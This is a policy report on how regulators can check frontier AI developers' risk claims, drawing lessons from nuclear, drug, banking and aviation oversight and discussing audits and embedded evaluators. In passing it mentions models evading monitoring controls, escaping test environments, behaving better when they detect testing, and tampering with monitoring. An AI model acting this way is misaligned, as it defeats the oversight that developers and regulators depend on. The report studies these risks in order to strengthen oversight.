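The bodies with legal power over developers have so far mostly reviewed documents. The two state agencies receive summaries, and the AI Office's public enforcement consists of written questions. The bodies that test models, such as AISI, cannot compel developers to cooperate, and their tests cover only parts of an estimate. The value of public oversight therefore currently depends heavily on how much a skilled reader can find in the documents.

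A skilled reader can notice that a scenario is missing. For example, if a developer's case against misuse assumes that its filters cover all traffic, a reader can ask whether any traffic bypasses them. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and a reader who asked this question then could not have answered it from a document that didn't mention the contractors.

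Careful reading alone can also reveal contradictions, such as the one Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's account of how strong Model 2 is. Resolving it would have required access to the model.

A reader can also reject a conclusion that the tests don't support, as METR did with Anthropic's claim about automated research. Sometimes simple statistics are enough. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 doesn't show that the rival is better. If a developer argued that a new model was safer because its score on a dangerous task had fallen from 87 to 83, a reader could reject the argument without running any tests.

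The table applies this kind of reading to statements that Anthropic has published.

| Published statement | What a reader can ask | What the document can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaded controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | How many outputs is that, and what share did the company monitor? (0.01% of 100 million is 10,000.) | Whether the monitor missed cases |
| Several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version | What changed between that version and the released one? | How the final model would have scored without safeguards |
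| Severe, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" | What number does that mean, and which evidence would change it? | Whether the model hides such misalignment |
| Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" uplift | Compared with which other tools, and for whom? | Whether better testers would have found more |

The entries in the last column have a common cause. A document records what the developer observed and chose to report, so a reader can't use it to find results that the developer omitted or never obtained. A more expert reader will ask better questions but still can't answer them alone.

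Reviewers can at least estimate how many visible faults they have missed. Suppose two people read a report separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's faults. If the two worked independently and all the faults were equally easy to spot, the second reader probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. In practice some faults are harder to spot than others, so the true number is probably higher. The method also covers only faults that a reader could find, which excludes undiscovered capabilities.

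### When checking becomes a ritual

Even faults that are visible in a document can go unnoticed if nobody checks it closely. The accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British public life in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its internal controls, and the organisation responds by building systems that leave good records. An audit can then reassure the public while showing little about whether the work is any good. In some organisations, a few staff deal with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. In others, people shift their effort to whatever the auditors measure.

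AI regulation already has some of these features. Under the EU's code of practice, developers define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting a risk. An official who confirms that a company followed its procedure has therefore checked compliance with rules the company wrote. The official may have learned something useful, that the company is well organised, but has not learned that its model is safe.

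Relying on a developer's evidence can end badly. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, an RAF Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but let its customer believe it had finished the task. QinetiQ supported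 the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, relying on outside consultants, and arguing that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He wanted to rename them "risk cases".

In the Nimrod case, a careful reader of the full hazard lists could have seen how many hazards were still open, so the case doesn't prove that document review is useless. The failure was in the reading, and a regulator can guard against it by asking for a list of unresolved hazards at the front of every report and making a named official respond to each one.

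The "safe anyway" assumption is harder to guard against, because past experience is real evidence. After 30 years without a given kind of accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in ten on its yearly probability. METR's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on a few weeks of public use. With many users, that can show that a fault is not common, but it provides very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a hundred years.

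Government reviewers can fall into the same habits. In the classified American process for testing models' cyber abilities, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* warns that no outside expert can catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations independently.

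### What documents are still good for

Developers can be held liable for their written claims. California's act forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly reports weak tests is unlikely to be penalized. The EU can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

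The word "incomplete" lets the AI Office recover some of the information lost in the evidence chain. A developer that volunteers one of five test results hasn't lied, but it breaks the law if the office formally requests every run of that test, including abandoned ones, and it sends only one. The reviewer has to know what to request, so expertise matters even when the whole exchange is on paper. Someone also has to be able to discover the missing runs, through logs or a whistleblower. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

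Documents also let a reviewer compare claims with later events. This is nearly impossible for estimates of catastrophes, which everyone hopes will never happen, but it can work for lesser events. Suppose a developer wrote that it expected its models to escape from a test environment about once in ten years, and three separate escapes followed within a year. If the estimate were right and escapes were independent of each other, the chance of three or more in a year would be about one in 6,500. A regulator could then insist that the developer revise its estimate. It could not do so if the developer had only written that escapes were "unlikely". The Commission's question about how OpenAI and Anthropic changed their risk assessments after the incidents is a step in this direction, because answering it requires comparing the assessments from before and after.

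Reading reports can also help reviewers decide which models to test when testing capacity is limited. In the hypothetical workload of 40 major models a year, re-estimating every model's risk took 40 full-time reviewers, more than the AI Office's evaluation unit had in July. If reviewers instead spent one person-week reading each report and re-estimated the risk of only the ten models that worried them most, they would need 440 person-weeks, or 11 full-time reviewers.

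Reviewers might pick the badly written reports for full testing and pass over a polished one with a wrong number in it. To reduce this risk, they could choose eight models on suspicion and two at random from the other 32. Each of the 32 would have about a 6% chance of a full test. That is too low to catch most errors, but a developer could no longer be sure that a well-written report would prevent a full test.

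## How regulators in other industries check firms' risk numbers

Nuclear operators, drug companies, banks and aircraft makers also estimate the risks of their own products and know more about those products than their regulators do. The regulators have had decades to work out how to check these estimates, and have settled on very different methods.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the checking themselves where failures could be severe and hard to predict, where checks were costly and involved sensitive information, and where a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI has many of these features, though Stein and colleagues treat the severity of its risks as unsettled. They think a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for auditing if the risks prove severe.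 They did not measure how well each regime works.

### Nuclear power: a second model of the same plant

A nuclear operator estimates its plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. It does this with a probabilistic risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong, how likely that is and what would follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same method, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*.

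The NRC also has its own risk models of the plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, so its staff can evaluate risks independently. The models grew out of simplified diagrams of possible accidents that NRC analysts used in the early 1980s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* likens the operator's model to a car's speedometer and the NRC's to a police radar gun.

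Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, and the chance that both fail is 0.001. If both fail, there is a 0.1 chance that staff cannot restore power before the core is damaged. This sequence adds 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003 to the core damage frequency, or three in a million a year. A full model adds up many such sequences.

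Now suppose an inspector finds that one generator was broken. The plant then depended on the other, which fails 3% of the time, so the frequency of this sequence was 90 in a million a year. The NRC takes the increase, 87 in a million, and multiplies it by the fraction of a year that the generator was broken.

That fraction is often disputed. If the generator last worked 60 days ago and nobody knows when it broke, analysts assume it was broken for half that time, which gives a risk increase of about 7 in a million. If it broke at the end of its last test, they count all 60 days and get about 14 in a million. The NRC handbook for risk analysts has a formula for each case, and both add repair time. The NRC rates a finding green if the increase is below 1 in a million, white up to 10, yellow up to 100 and red above that. The finding for this generator could therefore be white or yellow, depending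 on when it failed.

The NRC begins with a provisional rating. In one letter, the NRC told an operator that its plant had lost cooling while shut down. Plant staff had restored cooling well before the water could boil, so there was no harm. The NRC still rated the event above green in its own analysis, because no automatic system was available to inject water and the reactor's containment was not working. An operator that disagrees can submit its own analysis or argue its case at a meeting before the NRC decides on a final colour.

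These arguments can change the result. In 2013 a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell during maintenance at Arkansas Nuclear One, killing a worker and cutting off outside power to one of the two reactors. The NRC provisionally rated the finding for that reactor red, meaning an increase of more than 100 in a million. After the operator, Entergy, presented further evidence, the NRC lowered the rating to yellow. The two sides used the same kind of model, so they could argue about particular inputs rather than whether the plant was safe.

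The NRC spends roughly $900 million a year and recovers most of it through industry fees. This spending covers oversight of more than 90 power reactors and many other nuclear sites, including inspectors based at the plants, so the risk models probably account for only a small part of it.

Operating experience is too limited to confirm the total risk figures these models produce. If each of the 94 US reactors had a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 a year, there would be one core damage accident about every 1,000 years on average. But pumps and generators fail often enough for analysts to check those parts of the calculation. The NRC also studies near misses, including cases where the operator did nothing wrong, and pays special attention to any event that put the chance of core damage at one in 1,000 or more.

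A regulator's own model is less useful if it is too similar to the operator's. The NRC has worked hard to understand why its results differ from operators' results, and has narrowed some of the differences. Some differences are mistakes, but a regulator that kept adjusting its model until the two agreed would end up with a copy of the operator's. Both models could also omit the same hazard, so NRC guidance on uncertainty covers what a model leaves out as well as the accuracy of what it includes.

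### Medicines: the company's data, analysed again

A drug company gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates of how well its drug works and how often it causes harm. The FDA checks these estimates without running its own trial. It obtains each patient's results from the main trials, and its statisticians rerun the company's analysis and try other analyses.

Suppose a company reports 18 heart attacks among 2,000 people who took its drug and 17 among 2,000 who did not, counting only those that happened during treatment. A reviewer with the individual records could add heart attacks that happened after people stopped treatment, and might get 30 and 20. The ratio of the two rates would rise from about 1.06 to 1.5. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to 2.6, so the new count would not prove that the drug causes heart attacks, but it would be a good reason to ask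 for a larger trial. A reviewer with only the company's summary could object to the method but could not calculate the second ratio.

One such dispute concerned the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, ran a large trial called RECORD and reported no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart disease. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through patients' case records and argued that the trial had missed heart problems in people taking the drug. The FDA, which also had worrying results from other studies, restricted the drug's use and made the company commission an independent review of the cases. A team at Duke University reassessed them and largely agreed with the original result, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. A third party could settle the dispute because it had the detailed case records.

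This kind of checking needs many specialists. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams. The agency's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff before the job cuts of 2025, though not all of them review applications. Industry fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs, and in the 2025 financial year the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. A standard review takes about ten months after the FDA accepts the application for review.

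The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the transcripts of every test run and the code that scored them. With these, a reviewer could have calculated all three of METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol even if OpenAI had reported only one. Reanalysis would not reveal an ability that the testers failed to elicit, just as the FDA cannot find a side effect in children if no children took part in the trial.

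### Banking: estimates that set the bank's own costs

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, or capital, to absorb losses. Under rules that took effect in 2007, large European banks can base the amount on their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default within a year. With a lower estimate, the bank needs less capital, which saves it money. Supervisors first have to approve the models that produce these estimates. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then validate it every year.

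Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how accurate the approved models were, using German records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models, and these 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones, which mostly set a fixed capital charge. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but the estimates affected their capital requirements only for loans under the new rules.

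Behn and colleagues compared how two banks that had lent to the same company in the same year estimated the chance that it would default. The estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it affected how much capital the bank had to hold. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their models implied, because they charged higher interest on them. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

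When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not appear to have simply lowered their figures. The worst errors were in loans made after the reform, which suggests that the models became less reliable once capital depended on them. The bias was stronger where banks estimated more of the inputs themselves. It was weaker for the few borrowers with an outside credit rating, possibly because a supervisor could compare the rating with the bank's estimate.

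The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, later inspected their internal models itself. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% as severe. The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, of which 74% restricted how a bank could use a model or required the bank to adjust the model's results.

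For the models examined, the review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and investments scaled by risk) by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the basic international requirement of 8%, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their own models. It also noted that some of the faults arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently.

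The ECB's 12% and Behn and colleagues' 76% measure different things. The ECB checked whether models across the euro area complied with the rules, and a model that complies can still be wrong. Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates with the defaults that followed, in years that included a recession.

The ECB was also more likely to order a change when the rules set out the method banks had to use, as they did for calculating default rates. Such a change could directly raise a bank's capital requirement. When banks could design their own method, the ECB often told them to document, analyse or justify it better. An AI regulator may also find it harder to order changes, because the EU's code of practice lets developers define their own risk levels.

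The review took more than four years and far more people than the supervisors had. Before it began, they already had too few staff to handle banks' routine requests to approve models and model changes. They hired more people, moved staff from other inspections and relied heavily on consultants, whose contracts barred them from related work immediately afterwards. Inspectors used standard data requests, and other experts compared their reports, so that banks would be treated alike. The workload grew again after the review because supervisors had to check banks' fixes.

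### A limit on how much banks gain from their models

Regulators have also limited how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a rule called the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method, whatever its own models produce. The EU began phasing in the rule in 2025 and is due to reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

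Suppose the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, and an unbiased model would give €80 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €6.4 billion of capital under the unbiased model. A biased model that gave €50 billion would reduce this to €4 billion without the floor, saving the bank €2.4 billion. With the floor, the bank would need €5.8 billion, so the bias would save it only €0.6 billion.

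The floor works even if the supervisor cannot tell that the model is biased. The supervisor only needs to know the types and sizes of the bank's loans, which are much easier to check than a default probability. In the deterrence condition p × d × F ≥ G, the floor lowers G, the gain from a false report. If that gain is proportional to the capital saved, G falls by three-quarters here, so a supervisor could deter the bank with a quarter of the previous chance of detection.

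The floor can make an honest bank hold more capital than its risk justifies. If the bank's loans really were safe enough for a figure of €50 billion, it would have to hold €1.8 billion extra. The bank would also have less reason to choose safer borrowers, since they would not reduce its requirement any further. Europe allowed banks to use their own models partly because fixed charges had encouraged them to pick the riskiest loans in each category.

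For some risks, regulators have stopped accepting banks' own models. The final Basel standards rule them out for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud or system failures. They also bar banks from modelling how much they would lose in a default on some types of loan that rarely default. The ECB had found that banks struggled to get representative data on such loans. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and does not depend on the bank's risk estimates.

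### Aviation: a hazard assessment that the regulator saw late

Aircraft makers have to show that the worse the effects of a system failure would be, the less likely the failure is. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this requirement covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. MCAS activated on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

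*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which wrote the report, was a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. The calculation included a factor of one in 1,000 for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the system itself could fail once in 10,000 and still meet the target. JATR thought the factor came from guidance meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

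The assessment also depended on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance for test pilots allowed one second to notice a fault and three to respond, and Boeing assumed the same four-second total in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to be able to handle. If a surprised crew took 15 seconds, the stabiliser would move about four degrees. JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

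Expert reviewers might have questioned both assumptions, but the FAA had little opportunity to see them. It received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal documents. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds but did not update some of the documents it gave to the FAA. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several files, and JATR concluded that the FAA's engineers could not have learned key details from them.

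The FAA had also authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. It initially let them accept about 40% of the certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. There were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing these checks.

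Most aviation authorities delegate, which gives them access to experts they don't employ, and JATR did not conclude that delegation is unsafe in itself. But JATR believed that the design of MCAS would probably have become safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it.

After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA did its own risk analysis and forecast 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The FAA had already told airlines how crews should respond to the fault. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA finished the analysis on 3 December 2018 but did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

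The forecast may well have been too low. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time, so at the forecast rate, the chance of another fatal accident in the 14 weeks before the second crash was only about 1%. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the forecast relied on that figure and only 95 out of 100 crews would have reacted correctly in that time, the expected number of accidents would have been five times as high. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the method as producing very precise numbers from subjective judgements.

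The FAA later appointed independent experts to evaluate the redesigned system (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems.

### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

The four older industries have three advantages that AI regulators mostly lack.

| | Failures common enough to count | How long a design or method lasts | If the regulator is not convinced |
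|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Faults in pumps, valves and generators | Decades | It can inspect more often or order a shutdown |
| Medicines | Side effects seen in trials | The drug stays the same | The drug stays off the market |
| Bank loans | Defaults | Years | The bank uses the standard method |
| Aircraft | Component faults and minor incidents | Decades, with modifications | The aircraft gets no certificate |
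| Frontier AI models | Jailbreaks and misbehaviour in tests | Months | The release usually goes ahead |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk of accidents that almost never happen by using data on smaller failures. An AI reviewer could do something similar with failed safeguards, escapes from test environments and missed alerts, so the lack of data on AI catastrophes does not by itself rule out the comparison with nuclear regulation. But unlike a failed pump, a human attacker looks for ways around the other safety systems, and a misaligned model might too, so multiplying separate failure rates could give a total that is much too low.

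The short life of AI models is harder to overcome. German banks had to use a risk model for three years before a supervisor would approve it, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after less than three months. A developer might replace an AI model before a regulator had finished building an equivalent of SPAR for it. The regulator could reuse the parts that change slowly, such as threat scenarios and estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, and test only each new model's abilities and safeguards.

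AI also has no agreed method for calculating risk. When the NRC and a nuclear plant operator disagree about a risk estimate, they can usually find the input they disagree on. They couldn't do that if the estimate were a single rating in words. A regulator could require every AI developer to use the same threat scenarios, definitions and units, even while nobody knows the right values.

Regulators in older industries also had trouble when a technology was new or data were scarce. The FAA judged new software partly by decades-old assumptions about pilots, and bank regulators gave up on some models because there was too little data. These cases are closer to frontier AI than a routine check of a reactor pump is.

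Some of these methods do not depend on long experience. An AI regulator could require the full results of each test, as the FDA does for trials. It could also adapt Behn and colleagues' comparison, which exposed biased estimates without anyone knowing the true risk of each loan. Several groups, including some with nothing to gain from a low estimate, could estimate the same risk. If the developer's estimates were consistently lower across many models, the regulator would have good reason to suspect bias. The regulator would need to give every group the same evidence, because otherwise the developer could attribute the difference to knowing its models better.

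A regulator's power to withhold permission may matter more than any method of calculating risk. A bank that can't convince its supervisor that its model is sound has to use the standard method, and a drug company that can't convince its regulator can't sell its drug, so both have a strong reason to explain their figures. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require a developer to get its risk estimate approved before it releases a model. Under a milder rule than mandatory approval, the regulator could assign a cautious default value to any part of an estimate that the developer had failed to support, and require stronger safeguards until the developer supported it better.

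A minimum like the output floor would be harder to set for AI than for banks, which already had a standard method for calculating how much capital their loans required. Nobody knows how much security or filtering a given chance of catastrophe calls for. A badly chosen minimum could burden safe models and still be too weak for dangerous ones.

If a regulator produces its own estimate, it should decide beforehand what it will do with the result. The NRC assigns its colours by set thresholds, and a worse colour leads to more inspections. The FAA had a forecast of 15 fatal accidents, but the aircraft kept flying. An AI regulator could announce, for instance, that if its estimate is more than ten times the developer's, it will delay the release until the two sides find the input that caused the difference.

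The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator that delegates still needs timely information and its own experts. JATR wanted the FAA to hear about design changes and the assumptions behind them as early as possible, and to have enough experienced engineers to understand them. An AI regulator that let others do its testing would similarly need to know when a developer had given a model new tools or wider access, and to have staff who could tell whether the earlier tests still applied.

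## Private auditors and evaluators placed inside companies

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists can let others do some of the checking. The FAA used the aircraft maker's own employees, but an AI regulator could use firms and nonprofits that are independent of the developer. Private auditors can also pay specialists more than governments do. Suppose again that reviewing one model takes five people eight weeks. If each earned $1 million for a working year of 40 weeks, the review would cost $1 million in pay, which a large developer could easily afford.

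### Which checks governments could hand over

Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies to work out which checks suit private auditors. They scored each industry on factors including how severe its failures could be, how sensitive the auditor's information was and how much specialists earned. They then looked at who designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it. Public bodies do most of this work for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private parties do most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to audit and a failure usually does less harm.

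For AI, the study recommends that government staff or government-appointed specialists test for critical risks whenever the tests need more than black-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's decision-making and security, and run standard black-box tests. This division leaves governments with the work they find hardest to staff. In the invented misuse estimate, a private auditor might check whether the company followed its own rules on who could bypass the safeguards, while government specialists would test how much the model adds to the danger without safeguards.

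The estimate that a large country would need hundreds of public auditors comes from scaling the staff of existing American regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Stein and colleagues call it a rough first approximation. Quadrupling the industry's revenue would quadruple the estimate, even if the number of developers stayed the same. The study also ranks aviation among the industries with high public involvement, although the FAA had handed much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

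### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger role for private auditors, with four levels of audit so that readers can tell how much to trust an auditor's approval.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
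| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, full safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

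Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, the second level for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they rerun a sample of the company's tests. If a company misreported five of 100 tests, an auditor who reran 20 at random would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. Rerunning tests would not show that the company had left out an important one, so auditors also need time to design their own.

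The proposal also addresses two other weaknesses of document review. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst, like the sceptical regulator in Milgrom's model.

Brundage works at AVERI, and several co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from a rule that required more of it.

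### Access like an employee's

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving these evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could examine live systems, question staff and read internal records. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or explain why not.

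An evaluator with this access can compare a company's documents with its engineers' accounts and its systems' behavior. For example, an embedded evaluator at Anthropic could have asked which conversations bypassed the biological filters and checked the logs, perhaps finding the contractors' exchanges months earlier. Embedded evaluators can also study models that never leave the company and versions saved partway through training. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of misalignment can appear during training and later stop being visible, so a test of the finished model could miss them.

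Pilots in 2026 showed that such assessments are feasible and can find weaknesses the developer did not know about, though the pilots were small and short. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's arrangement began in November.

A review with a fixed end date is easier to plan, but the evaluators may find something unexpected too late to investigate it. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, like that of resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest American banks, because developers often change their internal systems. Where there are too few evaluators for that, they suggest regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

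They want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations.

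Evaluators would first take serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. If that person did not resolve them, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues see reports to government as a later step, for particularly serious problems that the company has failed to fix. Until developers agree to that step, a regulator might learn of a serious problem only from the public report.

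Evaluators who stay for years may come to see problems as the company's staff do. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Developers worry about their secrets, which they can protect by having evaluators work on company laptops and wait before joining a competitor. Developers also take a legal risk, because a court could order an evaluator to hand over their findings. A company can avoid this risk by refusing assessments while they are voluntary, which is an argument for making them compulsory.

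### Limits on the OpenAI investigation

The external investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident shows how much an invited reviewer still depends on the developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in all, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data.

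The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it planned to fix them or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about this incident from the answers, but not how likely another one was.

The investigators had no access to the main model, so nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated the model after the incident. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

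OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, but readers cannot check this themselves.

Although METR was unpaid, it had a reason to be tactful. It acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

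### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has also used non-public evidence to review Anthropic's written risk estimates. In its first such review, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. For its later review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

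In that review, METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. It still accepted Anthropic's overall rating.

Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%,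 so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

Five of the 16 people had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic's private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this. Nobody could have found the error from the summary in the public report.

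METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating such research. A reviewer working before release would not have had the evidence from public use. Reviewing this one section also took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, longer than most outside evaluators get before a release.

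These reviews are good evidence that outsiders with skill and access can find faults in a developer's reasoning, but not that developers will always allow such reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out, as Mowshowitz noted. METR later reviewed the misalignment section.

### New audit rules and promises

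Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue.

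The law requires a yearly audit of the developer's compliance with its rules on managing risk. An auditor could confirm that a company had published and followed a safety framework without deciding whether its risk estimates were correct. The maximum penalties, $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for a later one, are also too small to deter a company that expects to earn $100 million from an early release, even if the state is certain to catch the violation.

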